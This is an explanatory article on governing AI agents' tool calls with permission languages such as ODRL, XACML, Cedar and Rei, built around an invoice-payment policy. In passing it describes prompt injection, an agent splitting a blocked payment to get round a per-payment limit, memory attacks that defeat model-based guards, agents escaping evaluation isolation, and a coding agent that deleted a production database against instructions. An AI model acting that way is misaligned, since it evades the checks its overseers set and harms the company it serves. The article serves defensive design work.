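# Can formal rights expression languages govern what autonomous AI agents may do?

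## How a permission language states a rule and where an agent meets it

A rights expression language is a machine-readable way to state who may do what with a thing, and under which conditions. Engineers designed the earliest ones in the 1990s so that publishers could sell electronic books and music with terms of use that a device could read and apply. Access-control languages are narrower. They state the rules that software uses to permit or deny a single request, such as a doctor's request to open a medical record. Researchers and standards bodies now look to both kinds of language for ways to limit AI agents.

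### Agents, tool calls and two places for a limit

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls with little or no human direction. A tool call is a structured request to software outside the model. To pay an invoice, for example, the model writes the name of a payment function with an invoice number, an amount and a payee, and ordinary program code reads that text and makes the payment. Rules can refer to a tool call's action and parameters because both are named, much as they are in a request to play a song.

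A company that wants to limit its agent can write the limit into the model's instructions as a prose policy. It can also put the limit at an enforcement point, the place in the software where a program allows or blocks a tool call. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) compare the two using the example of an agent that books a holiday. The user could paste a credit card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget. The budget then holds only as long as the model behaves reliably and nobody tricks it. An attacker could trick it by prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page or document that the model takes for an instruction. In the arrangement they prefer, the booking service stores the card and enforces an explicit spending limit. A purchase over the limit then fails even if the model misreads the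 budget or an attacker persuades it to ignore the budget, though a foolish purchase under the limit still goes through. Removing the payment tool altogether is also possible, but coarse, because the agent then can't make any payments.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices under this policy:

1. The agent may pay approved suppliers up to 5,000 euros per payment.
2. It may make at most three payments a day.
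3. It must notify the finance officer within an hour of each payment.
4. It must not pay an invoice that looks irregular unless the officer agrees.

A program can check the payment limit in clause 1 using the tool call and a list of suppliers. To check the daily cap in clause 2, it needs a record of earlier calls, because each payment uses up part of the permission. This is called a consumable permission. Together, the two clauses limit losses to 15,000 euros a day. Clause 3 is an obligation, a duty that comes with being permitted to do something else, and the agent has to meet it only after the money has been paid. Clause 4 requires a judgement about how an invoice looks.

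### From digital books to access control

Mark Stefik, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, originated the idea of attaching machine-readable usage rights to digital works. Xerox filed for a patent on it in November 1994 and called the language the Digital Property Rights Language. The first versions used the programming language Lisp; an edition in XML, a general markup format, followed in November 1998. In that edition's manual, Xerox's *The Digital Property Rights Language* (1998), the publisher lists rights such as play, print, copy and loan, each with optional conditions on time, access and fees. In one example, a consumer may play a title for five cents an hour. The manual also states, "Any right not in the list is not granted." This convention is now called default deny.

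The language relied on other systems for enforcement. Xerox assumed there would be "trusted systems", meaning players, printers and servers that publishers could rely on to honour the terms. According to the manual, the security of these systems depends on boundaries that somebody might break, such as program code that users are not supposed to alter.

Microsoft and Xerox then founded a company, ContentGuard, which developed the language into XrML, the eXtensible Rights Markup Language. XrML's second version replaced the fixed list of media rights with a small abstract core and became the basis of the rights language in MPEG-21, an international standard for multimedia. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) started separately in 2000, for the same market. The Open Mobile Alliance, a mobile industry body, adopted it for protected content on phones, and in February 2018 the World Wide Web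 Consortium (W3C) made version 2.2 a web standard. By then ODRL's scope had widened from selling media to stating terms for data and services of any kind. Digital rights management, the business for which ODRL was created, had fallen well short of its makers' hopes.

Access control languages developed separately. OASIS, a standards consortium, ratified the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) in 2003. It released version 3.0 in 2013 and corrected it in 2017. OASIS is still developing the standard, and its *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* is a draft from February 2026. Rego and Cedar are newer languages for access control.

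### The parts of an ODRL policy

W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines party, asset and action. A party is a person, group, organisation or agent with a role in a rule. W3C describes an agent as "a person or thing that takes an active role", so software can hold a permission under the existing definition. An asset is whatever the rule concerns, which can be a file, a service, a physical object or a collection of these. An action is an operation on an asset.

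Rules combine parties, assets and actions, and take one of three forms. A permission allows an action on an asset if all its constraints are satisfied and all its duties are fulfilled. A prohibition forbids an action when its constraints are satisfied, and can include a remedy, which is a duty for whoever violates the prohibition. A duty requires someone to perform an action, and can include a consequence, which is a further duty that applies if the first is not fulfilled. If a permission and a prohibition conflict, the permission prevails when the policy's `conflict` setting is `perm`, and the prohibition prevails when it is `prohibit`. Under the default setting, `invalid`, the conflict voids the entire policy.

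A constraint compares two values, as in "number of uses, less than, 10". A constraint attached to a rule sets a condition for the rule to apply. A constraint attached to an action, which W3C calls a refinement, narrows what counts as that action, so "print" becomes "print at no more than 1,200 dots per inch".

ODRL's core vocabulary is small, and communities extend it through profiles, which are published lists of extra terms. Profiles are also a safeguard, because software that does not recognise the profile named in a policy must stop processing that policy.

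### Clause 1 in JSON

JSON is a plain-text format of names and values, and the usual way to write ODRL. The payment limit looks like this, with the prefix `inv:` marking identifiers that belong to the company:

```json
{
  "@context": "invoice-context.jsonld",
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "uid": "inv:policy-1",
  "profile": "inv:payment-profile",
  "permission": [{
    "assigner": "inv:company",
    "assignee": "inv:invoice-agent",
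    "target": { "@type": "AssetCollection", "uid": "inv:invoices" },
    "action": [{
      "rdf:value": { "@id": "inv:payInvoice" },
      "refinement": [{
        "leftOperand": "payAmount",
        "operator": "lteq",
        "rightOperand": { "@value": "5000.00", "@type": "xsd:decimal" },
        "unit": "inv:euro"
      }]
    }],
    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "recipient",
      "operator": "isPartOf",
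      "rightOperand": { "@id": "inv:approved-suppliers" }
    }]
  }]
}
```

The `@context` line points to a file that links each short word, whether from ODRL or the company, to its definition. The `@type` line determines whether the policy grants anything. An Agreement grants its rules from one party to another, an Offer only proposes them, and a Set, which software assumes if the author omits the type, grants nothing to anyone. `uid` is the policy's identifier, and `profile` identifies the company's extra vocabulary.

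The permission comes next. Its `assigner` is the company, which grants the permission, and its `assignee` is the agent, which receives it. The `target` is the asset, here the company's whole collection of invoices.

The company has to define its own term for the action. ODRL once had an action called `pay`, but W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018) lists it as deprecated in favour of `compensate`, which means paying for the use or sale of the asset. That doesn't fit here, because the asset is the invoice and the company is paying for paper. The profile therefore defines `payInvoice`. ODRL requires a new action to be placed under one of two top-level actions, `use` or `transfer`, and `use` is the natural choice.

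The refinement requires the payment amount to be less than or equal to 5,000.00 euros. The constraint requires the recipient to be a member of the collection of approved suppliers. An author could also have written the supplier condition as a refinement, since W3C allows these left-hand terms in either position, and for a permission the result would be the same.

The policy's JSON contains only an identifier for the supplier list, so another system has to store the current list.

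### One request, from the agent to the bank

ODRL's information model describes policies but does not specify the systems that evaluate and enforce them. The standard account of those systems is OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), which separates the policy engine from the enforcement point. The policy engine, which OASIS calls the "policy decision point", evaluates a request against the rules and returns a decision, and the enforcement point acts on it. This lets a company keep its rules in one place and enforce them in many places.

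Suppose the agent makes a tool call to pay a supplier, Brandt Paper, 3,200 euros for invoice 17. It has made one other payment today. The finance department has already written the policy and loaded it into the engine.

The call arrives first at the enforcement point, a gateway in front of the payment system. A component called the context handler rewrites the call in a standard form that lists the requester, the action, the resource and any further details, and passes it to the engine. The request lacks two facts the engine needs: whether Brandt Paper is an approved supplier and how many payments the agent has made today. The engine requests them through the context handler from what OASIS calls policy information points, which here would be the supplier database and the payment log. It then evaluates the rules. The amount is under the limit, the supplier is on the list and the payment count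 is one, so the engine returns Permit, with an obligation to notify the finance officer. The gateway fulfils the obligation and releases the payment.

In OASIS's numbered sequence, the gateway discharges the obligation before the release. A notice due after payment doesn't fit that order well, so the gateway would have to schedule the message. Version 3.0 also has no standard definitions for obligations, so the policy's writer and the gateway's operator must agree beforehand on what "notify" means. The gateway must deny access if it does not understand an obligation or cannot discharge it.

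Suppose the invoice is for 6,200 euros. No rule permits or forbids the payment, so the engine returns NotApplicable. If the supplier database were down, the engine could return Indeterminate instead. A gateway that follows default deny treats everything except Permit as a refusal, so it would block the payment in both cases. The agent would get an error message and might write to the finance officer. It might also try two payments of 3,100 euros. Both would go through, because clause 1 limits the size of each payment, not the invoice total, and the daily limit still allows two more payments.

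This split is in current use for agents. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises the messages between enforcement points and policy engines, so that a company can combine products from different makers. Olivier, writing for the OpenID Foundation, which produced the standard, stresses that it covers only this interface and is not a policy language. A request has four parts (subject, action, resource and context). The policy engine always returns a refusal as a normal response, never as an error code, so that a gateway can tell a refused request from a malformed one. The OpenID Foundation has also drafted a profile that maps requests from other systems into those four parts, starting with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

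### Three questions to ask of any rule

Three questions about a rule for an agent are easy to confuse: whether the language can state it, whether everyone will interpret it the same way, and whether anything can enforce it. Stefik's colleagues considered all three in 1998. Xerox wanted a language expressive enough for many kinds of commerce, with meanings so clearly defined that different systems would interpret a right in the same way, and with terms that computers could enforce in practice. The payment limit does well on all three counts if there is a gateway and an up-to-date supplier list, but the rest of the invoice policy does less well.

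To express the daily cap in ODRL, an author would naturally write "count, at most 3" beside "time interval, one day", where `count` is the number of times someone has performed the action. But W3C defines `timeInterval` as a recurring period before the next execution of the action, which leaves the combined meaning open. One programmer will read the pair as three payments per day, while another, following the definition, could read it as three payments in all, with a day's wait between them. Under either reading, an outside system must update the number of payments so far after each one, and ODRL has a `status` property to hold that number.

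ODRL can also express the notice to the finance officer, as an `inform` duty with the officer as `informedParty`. But a duty attached to a permission is a pre-condition of that permission, and W3C defines `inform` as reporting that an action has been performed. Read strictly, these definitions would require the agent to report the payment before it was allowed to make it. A policy author can instead make the notice a free-standing obligation of the policy, but then it has no built-in link to any particular payment. Disputes about how to read ODRL extend beyond these two terms. The notice is also hard to enforce, because a gateway that can only block calls cannot make an agent send a message, though it could send the message itself.

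Half of clause 4 is easy to state. ODRL has an `obtainConsent` duty with a `consentingParty`, and W3C's note on the term suggests case-by-case approval, which is what the company wants from its finance officer. Because the duty is a pre-condition, the officer must consent before the agent pays. An author who instead writes a plain prohibition on paying irregular invoices, next to the permission in clause 1, has to remember to set `conflict`, or the first irregular invoice may void the whole policy.

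ODRL has no term for the other half, "looks irregular." The company's profile can define one, such as `inv:irregular`, but that doesn't specify how to test an invoice for irregularity. Xerox met the same problem and limited its language to facts that a trusted system could establish reliably, from digital certificates or from parameters it controlled, such as a secure clock. This excluded a right to "play for educational purposes," so the manual proposes instead a right to play for any user who holds a valid educator's certificate. The invoice company could similarly have the gateway hold any invoice whose bank account differs from the supplier's last one, or whose amount exceeds the purchase order. Both tests are exact and a program can run them, but a second copy of an old invoice, with a new number and the usual bank account, would pass both.

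## The case for permit-or-deny rules checked outside the model

People who favour permit-or-deny rules accept that no exact test will catch every irregular invoice. They argue that a company should work out which limits a program can check, and have a program check them on every tool call. The company can still instruct the agent to use good judgement, but doesn't depend on the agent doing so. If the rules are simple, other software can also search them for mistakes before they take effect.

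### Small error rates over many calls

A language model picks its output by probability, so it can follow an instruction on one run and break it on the next. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), said in a speech that an agent that goes wrong in 0.1% of its steps has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error (Mzekandaba, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, 2026). If errors are independent, the figure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or nearer 37%. The invoice agent would make 750 payments a year, with three on each of 250 working days. If it had a 0.1% chance per payment of ignoring the limit in clause 1, it would have a 53% chance of breaking the limit at least once in a year.

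A gateway limits the damage an agent's errors can do, but it doesn't raise the agent's success rate, which is what Garman's figure measures. When the gateway blocks a wrong payment, the correct one still hasn't been made.

Averages also understate the danger from attackers, who look for the inputs that make a model fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, argues that attackers have repeatedly needed little extra effort to evade defences built into models. It proposes treating the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, assuming nothing about its behaviour and checking every action that could affect something valuable. The check works the same way whether a planted instruction, an honest mistake or a misaligned goal caused the bad request.

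That protection holds only if every relevant action passes through the check and the checking software can withstand attacks by the agent. The paper cites an incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### "Pretty Please"

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) uses the term "Pretty Please policy enforcement" for writing a rule into a prompt and counting on the model to obey. In one of its examples, a coding agent deleted a production database after its user had clearly told it to make no changes. The rule was exact, and databases have had access controls for decades, so no one had to rely on the prompt to enforce it.

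Baracaldo's argument rests on that last point. Baracaldo places policies on a scale from strict to fuzzy, and enforcement mechanisms on a scale from hard (deterministic) to soft (dependent on a model's behaviour). "Pretty Please" is the mismatch where someone uses a prompt to enforce a strict policy even though a hard mechanism is available. Nobody has an exact test for flattery, so soft enforcement is the best available option for a rule against flattering users. Baracaldo also sees nothing wrong with putting limits in the prompt as guidance, since they may help the agent make suitable plans.

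Baracaldo doubts that a second model set to watch the first would be enough, and points to an attack that works through an agent's long-term memory. The attack defeated four agents whose access rules were in their prompts, and three systems that use models to guard other agents (GuardAgent, AGrail and ShieldAgent). These results concern particular designs, but they weaken the idea that a guard that is itself a model adds an independent layer.

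By this test, clauses 1 and 2 of the invoice policy belong in a gateway. Clause 4 is fuzzy, except for the part about the officer's consent.

### How Cedar reaches a decision

Cedar is an open-source access-control language from AWS. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains its use in a gateway between agents and their tools. A Cedar request has the same four parts as a request in the OpenID Foundation's standard, but Cedar calls the subject (whoever is asking) the "principal". The context holds further facts, such as the parameters of a tool call.

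Each policy starts with `permit` or `forbid`, followed by the principals, actions and resources it covers. It can add conditions, which must be true in a `when` clause and false in an `unless` clause. Clause 1 looks like this:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Inv::Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Inv::Action::"payInvoice",
  resource is Inv::Invoice
)
when {
  context.payee in Inv::SupplierList::"approved" &&
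  context.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.amountCents <= 500000
};
```

The amount is in whole cents, so 5,000 euros is written as 500,000. The word `in` tests whether the payee belongs to the group of approved suppliers, and the company's software must send the membership data with the request. The currency line stops the agent from paying 5,000 pounds under a limit meant for euros.

To decide, the engine evaluates every policy against the request. If any `forbid` policy matches, the answer is Deny. If none does and at least one `permit` policy matches, the answer is Allow. Otherwise it is Deny. Writing $p_i(r)$ for "permit policy $i$ matches request $r$" and $f_j(r)$ for the same with a forbid policy, the whole procedure is

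$$\text{Allow}(r) \iff \Big(\bigvee_i p_i(r)\Big) \land \lnot \Big(\bigvee_j f_j(r)\Big).$$

Cedar policies have no order or priority, and there is no conflict setting for an author to forget. Cedar returns Deny for the 6,200-euro invoice. The XACML engine returned NotApplicable, which meant the system needed a gateway written to treat that result as a refusal.

AWS distinguishes the facts in a request by where they come from. In its example of a shop that gives bulk discounts, the customer's tier comes from an identity token that the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. The invoice policy also mixes these two kinds of facts. The agent supplies the amount and the payee, which is safe if the payment system pays exactly that amount to exactly that payee. If the agent also supplied a bank account number, the policy above would allow a payment that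 paired an approved supplier's name with a stranger's account.

The AWS gateway also uses Cedar at an earlier stage, when an agent requests the list of available tools. The gateway leaves out any tool that the current policies would always deny, so an agent with no permission to make payments is not shown the payment tool.

### What Cedar's limits make possible

Cedar has no loops and keeps nothing in memory between requests, so evaluation always finishes, and AWS says the running time is usually proportional to the size of the input. The same restrictions let software translate a set of policies into a logical formula. A program called a solver can then find a request that makes the formula true or prove that none exists, whereas testing covers only the requests that somebody thought to try.

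AWS gives several examples of mistakes that this analysis catches. One policy requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, so it can never permit anything. Another permits discounts on orders of 100 items or more, or of fewer than 100, which is every order. In a third case, one rule permits refunds under 100 dollars for gold customers, but another prohibits refunds under 500 dollars for gold and platinum customers. The prohibition overrides the permission, so the permission never has any effect.

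Comparing two versions of a policy may be more useful in practice, because people edit policies for years. The solver looks for a request that the new version allows and the old one denied. In AWS's example, an author adds a quantity condition to an exception for limited-edition products. The new policy permits more orders, although the edit looks like a restriction, because the exception now blocks fewer of them. An order for 73 limited-edition items, previously blocked, is now allowed. If someone replaced the `&&` before the amount in clause 1 with `||` ("or"), the comparison would report the new version as more permissive, since it would allow a payment of a million euros to an approved supplier.

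In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) applies this kind of reasoning at NVIDIA to long-running agents whose permissions change many times as they work. Human reviewers don't keep up well with so many changes.

The solver can only compare the rules with each other. If someone types an extra zero in clause 1, the limit becomes 50,000 euros, and the policy is wrong but still consistent and apparently useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which otherwise strongly supports this approach, lists verifying that a policy captures what people intended as an open research problem.

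Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, lets authors express more than Cedar does, but this makes general questions about a set of policies harder to settle automatically. A Rego policy can work through collections of data, fetch outside information during evaluation and return structured results, such as a list of reasons, whereas Cedar returns only Allow or Deny.

### The daily cap and the notice in Cedar

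Cedar can't count the day's payments, because it has no record of past requests. The gateway has to read the number from the payment log and put it in the context. One more condition in the `permit` policy then enforces clause 2:

```cedar
context.paymentsToday < 3
```

This line is safer inside the `permit` policy because Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error, for instance when a fact is missing. Some authors would instead write the cap as a separate `forbid` policy that applies once the count reaches three. If the gateway then failed to send the count, Cedar would ignore the `forbid` policy and the `permit` policy would let the payment through. With the line inside the `permit` policy, a missing count disables the permission and the agent can't pay. Cedar can also check policies and requests against a schema that lists the facts each kind of request must contain, so a company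 that uses this check would catch the omission earlier.

Cedar also leaves timing to the gateway. Suppose the agent has made two payments and sends two more calls at the same moment. Cedar may check both calls against a count of two and permit both, for a total of four. To prevent this, the gateway has to handle payment calls one at a time or reserve a place in the count before it requests a decision. For clause 2, Cedar only compares two numbers, and ordinary code handles everything else.

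Cedar has no native way to express clause 3, the notice to the finance officer. It returns Allow or Deny and the policies responsible, with no place for an obligation. The gateway could still send the notice itself, as it could under ODRL. The company could also add a fact to the context and deny new payments while an earlier notice is overdue. That would stop the agent from paying more invoices, but nobody would have told the officer about the payment already made, and the rule would have no effect after the last payment of the day.

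### Rules that depend on earlier calls

The daily cap is one case of a wider weakness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds that all of them involved information flowing where it shouldn't have. In one, the maker of a coding agent required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but allowed a common network utility to run without it. Reading a file and running that utility can each be harmless, but the damage came from doing one after the other. A rule that looks at a single request cannot connect the two.

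AWS released Dogwood, an extension for such cases, in August 2026. *AI Agent Authorization Beyond Authentication* (McDaniel, 2026) describes it as built on Cedar and able to authorise a tool call based on the sequence of actions before it. McDaniel, who works for GitGuardian, a seller of tools for protecting credentials, argues that an agent with a valid identity, an approved tool and a permitted resource can still take an action that is dangerous because of what it has already done. A Dogwood-style rule could deny outgoing messages after the agent has opened a confidential file. It could also replace the gateway's counter for clause 2 if the language can count earlier events as well as check their order.

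NVIDIA is adopting Cedar in OpenShell, its open-source software for running agents in isolation from the rest of a computer system. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts shared infrastructure projects, accepted OpenShell as an early-stage project in November 2026 (CNCF, 2026). In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) explains that NVIDIA chose Cedar partly because comparison of its policies is decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always reaches a yes or no. Cedar is also an open industry standard and offers a path to temporal policies, which are rules about the order of events. Raman lists both the prover that would compare policies and the temporal policies as future work.

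The most ambitious product so far is AWS Greenlight, which opened in preview in December 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations until a team allows them. A language model drafts policies from the company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and checks for routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. After approval, a gateway or an isolated environment enforces the policies where the agent can't edit them.

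The analyst Frank Dickson points out in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that enforcement outside the agent isn't new. AWS's earlier gateway did it, and so does a toolkit Microsoft released in April. Dickson thinks Greenlight adds a search through possible sequences of calls for any path that breaks a rule, including paths that combine individually harmless permissions. Its rules can also depend on what has already happened during the task.

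AWS's documentation, as Dickson summarises it, lists several limits of the proofs. The proofs assume that tools report accurately what they did, so they don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling. Some checks end without an answer. The permission check covers the gateway that the user names, but doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach a different one. That last gap could matter a good deal for the invoice company, because an agent with a second route to the bank could bypass the payment limit.

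The launch reports describe plans rather than results. Pogorelec reports that LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, wants to check its agents against thousands of lending policies, and that Delta Air Lines intends to verify that its agents follow airline rules. Neither company has supplied a count of violations before and after introducing such checks.

Narrow permissions can stop an attack that needs a tool or an argument the task doesn't require. They are less effective against an attack that stays within the permissions. For example, a planted instruction to pay an approved supplier 4,900 euros that the company doesn't owe would satisfy clause 1.

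### What structured permissions leave out

South and colleagues also want limits enforced outside the model, but they find three drawbacks in structured permission languages, in which they include XACML and ODRL. These languages handle resources better than tasks. It is easy to make a directory read-only but hard to specify which operations "draft a financial report" covers. Policies also become long when there are many resources and tasks, especially on the open web. Finally, they tend to be specific to one environment and need updating for another.

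The objection about tasks is the most serious. The agent's task is to pay what the company owes, but clause 1 only sets the largest payment and the permitted recipients. Defenders can reply that a limit is meant to cap losses, and that under clause 2 the company can lose at most 15,000 euros a day, paid to suppliers it knows and might recover the money from. That is a decent answer for payments, but a weaker one for an agent that sends emails or edits contracts, where one permitted action can do harm with no upper limit.

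The policies' length and lack of portability mostly make them harder to write and maintain. Cedar's analysis makes a large collection of policies easier to manage, though someone still has to write them. Names such as `payInvoice` and `amountCents` are specific to this company's system, and a different payment service would need its own.

South and colleagues propose combining structured rules on resources with instructions in ordinary language. The structured rules are the foundation because they hold even when an attacker has tricked the model. Users state what they want, a model turns it into formal rules, and the users review the result. In their example, a user allows an agent to work in the directories for "projectAlpha" but not in the financial folders, and the model writes a policy that denies access to a folder named "financials2023". The review matters because the rest of the policy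 determines whether the agent can open new folders. If the policy allows everything else under projectAlpha, the agent will have access to next year's financial folder. If it lists the allowed folders one by one, default deny will block every new folder, whether or not it is financial.

They would also send some requests to a person. A policy can permit routine cases, forbid clearly bad ones and require approval for the rest. The invoice company might let payments up to 5,000 euros through automatically and send larger ones to the finance officer. People who see too many requests may start to approve them without reading them, and AWS raises the same problem with using human approval as the main control.

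Commercial products now follow much of this plan. According to AWS's documentation, a developer can write a rule in plain English and get candidate Cedar policies. Software then checks these against the list of tools and tests for conditions that are too broad, too narrow or impossible to satisfy. Those checks would catch a draft that permits every payment, but not one that applies the 5,000 euro limit to each invoice when the company meant each payment. Somebody who knows what the company meant still has to read the draft.

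## The case for languages with obligations, waivers and ranked rules

Cedar can return only Allow or Deny, so it cannot express clause 3 of the invoice policy, which requires notice to the finance officer. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, see this as a gap in access-control languages generally. They agree that a program outside the model should check every tool call, but they think a company also needs rules that state what an agent must do after a permitted act, when that duty is waived, and which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

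The examples offered for these languages are ordinary office rules. One requires compliance officers to log each access to a regulated dataset within a minute. In Cedar or Rego, a policy writer would have to add a second rule that looks for the log entry and link the two by hand. In another example, an organisation forbids exporting any dataset, one of its projects lets members export a particular one, and a subpoena may require an export despite the ban.

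They also describe what they call authority creep. A financial company introduces an agent as a cautious pilot, then gradually removes confirmation steps and raises limits. Eventually the agent has the powers of a high-risk system with only the oversight of a pilot, though nobody decided that it should. They argue that if the limits are explicit rules, somebody has to authorise any increase.

### Permission, prohibition, obligation, dispensation

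Joshi and colleagues use Rei, an older policy language based on deontic logic, the study of reasoning about what agents may and must do. Like ODRL, Rei has permissions, prohibitions and obligations. It also has dispensations, which release somebody from an obligation. A dispensation doesn't permit anything else, so a person excused from filing a report on a payment may still have no right to make the payment.

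Rei also has rules about rules, called meta-policies. One kind specifies which of two named rules takes priority. ODRL's `conflict` setting is coarser, since it gives priority to either all permissions or all prohibitions in a policy.

Rei policies use the formats of the Semantic Web, a set of standards for describing things so that software can draw conclusions about them. A description can state that genetic test results are a kind of protected health information. A prohibition on reading protected health information then covers genetic test results too, and any type added to the category later. Joshi and colleagues argue that people writing Cedar policies must list every type or maintain a separate list. That is somewhat unfair because Cedar can test whether something belongs to a group, though the company's software must supply the membership data.

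### How AgenticRei handles a tool call

Joshi and colleagues' prototype, AgenticRei, works in three steps: extract, evaluate and apply. If the invoice agent calls the payment tool for invoice 17, a component between the agent and its tools intercepts the call and reduces it to a subject (the invoice agent), an action ("pay") and a resource (invoice 17). It also collects any credentials that came with the call, such as an officer's approval, and discards those from issuers the policy doesn't trust.

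The policy engine then searches the loaded rules and descriptions for a match. It returns Permit, Prohibit or Default-Deny, and a Permit can carry obligations. A timeout, a program error or a missing rule produces Default-Deny.

In the last step, the software either runs the tool or sends the agent a message about the policy violation. If the permission carries an obligation, a component called the obligation manager records it with a deadline. The software then adds the text of the obligation to the tool's result, where the agent will read it. If nobody discharges the obligation by the deadline, the manager raises an alert. Messages between agents go through the same steps as tool calls.

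In preliminary measurements on one computer, a complete decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The search took less than one, and most of the rest was time spent sending the question to the engine and getting the answer back. The engine is fast because it works out most of the consequences of the rules when it loads them, so each call needs little more than a lookup.

### A payments policy with an exception and a waiver

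The fullest example that Joshi and colleagues give is a policy for an agent that makes payments for a financial company. It has these parts:

| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | The payment is of the "high-value" type | The agent may not make it |
| Permission | The agent holds an approval from the treasury authority named in the policy | The agent may make the payment |
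| Obligation | The agent makes a payment under that permission | The agent must file a report with FinCEN, the US financial-crimes agency |
| Dispensation | The other party is legally exempt from such reports | The agent need not file |
| First priority rule | The permission and the prohibition both apply | The permission wins |
| Second priority rule | The dispensation and the obligation both apply | The dispensation wins |

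If the agent attempts a high-value payment without approval, only the prohibition matches, so the engine returns Prohibit. Once the agent gets approval from the treasury authority and tries again, the permission also matches and takes priority, so the engine returns Permit with the duty to file a report. A dispensation removes that duty if the other party is exempt, but the agent still needs approval for the payment.

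A Cedar `forbid` policy with an `unless` clause naming the treasury authority could produce the same two verdicts, so Joshi and colleagues go too far in claiming that ordinary engines can't express this kind of exception. Their case is stronger for the report and its waiver, because Cedar can't return either.

Ranked rules also make policies harder to review. In Cedar, a new `permit` policy can never override an existing `forbid`, but in Rei a new permission can override an existing prohibition if somebody adds a priority rule with it, so a reviewer has to check the rankings as well as the rules. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei lacks the kind of advance analysis that would find such conflicts.

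The example is also unfinished. It has no permission for ordinary payments, so default deny would block every payment without treasury approval. It also doesn't state the amount that makes a payment "high-value". The extracting component applies that label before the payment reaches the engine, so whoever controls the labelling sets the threshold. That weakens the argument about authority creep, because somebody could raise the threshold without changing any rule in the table.

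AgenticRei is still a prototype. It simulates credential checks by comparing the issuer's name with a trusted list, without verifying a signature. Joshi and colleagues are still working on connecting it to commercial agent software. They report no trial that tested whether an agent carried out an obligation it received.

### Clause 3 in Rei

The notice to the finance officer closely resembles another of their examples, in which an agent that installs software must notify the chief information security officer. Adapted to the invoice company, with definitions of the prefixes and of the two constraints left out, it looks like this:

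```turtle
inv:PayInvoice     a action:DomainAction .
inv:NotifyOfficer  a action:DomainAction .

inv:Ob_Notify a deontic:Obligation ;
    deontic:actor      inv:InvoiceAgent ;
    deontic:action     inv:NotifyOfficer ;
    deontic:obligedTo  inv:FinanceOfficer ;
    rdfs:comment       "Notify the officer within one hour of payment." .

inv:Perm_Pay a deontic:Permission ;
    deontic:actor      inv:InvoiceAgent ;
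    deontic:action     inv:PayInvoice ;
    deontic:constraint inv:WithinLimit, inv:ApprovedSupplier ;
    deontic:provision  inv:Ob_Notify .
```

The first block defines the two actions. The second requires the agent to notify the officer. The third is the permission from clause 1, and its last line attaches the obligation, so each permitted payment creates a duty to notify. A notice written as a free-standing obligation in ODRL lacks this link to the payment.

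The hour appears only in a comment, which the engine doesn't interpret. Joshi and colleagues also put the 15-day limit for the FinCEN report only in a comment. The obligation manager does track deadlines, so the company would have to enter the hour there too and keep the two consistent.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish between issuing an obligation and discharging it. AgenticRei can guarantee that the obligation is issued, because it records the duty before the agent sees the result of the payment. Discharge depends on the agent, which receives a text instruction to notify the officer and may or may not comply. For the notice itself, the company still relies on what Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, although the notice now has a deadline.

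### Duties in ODRL, XACML and AOPL

Older languages differ in which parties they place duties on and in what happens when nobody performs them. In ODRL, failing to perform a duty can trigger a further duty, called a consequence. In an example from W3C, a party that fails to delete a document must pay ten euros to a charity and still delete the document. The standard doesn't allow a consequence to have its own consequence. An agent that ignored the first duty might ignore the second as well, and a fine does little to deter an agent that has no money.

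Deadlines also matter in ODRL. W3C's unfinished draft on how software should evaluate ODRL policies includes an obligation to pay 500 euros, with no time limit. If nobody pays, its status is "not-set" and never becomes a violation, because the payment could still come.

XACML places its obligations on the gateway, not on the agent. They can accompany a refusal as well as a permission, as webfarmr.eu's *What is a XACML Obligation?* explains, so the gateway could also notify the finance officer about the 6,200-euro invoice it blocked. But the policy engine receives no report of whether the gateway carried out an obligation, as a contributor to OASIS's 2012 mailing-list discussion *XACML 3.0 Obligations* points out. Joshi and colleagues similarly criticize XACML for having no way to track an obligation from issue to discharge.

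The Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), designed by Gelfond and Lobo, is for agents that plan by logical search. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, describe its rules. An author can permit or forbid an action with `permitted`, or require one with `obl`. The word `normally` marks a rule that allows exceptions, and `prefer(d1, d2)` ranks one such rule above another. Clause 3, without its deadline, would be:

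```text
obl(notify(officer, I)) if paid(I), ¬notified(officer, I)
```

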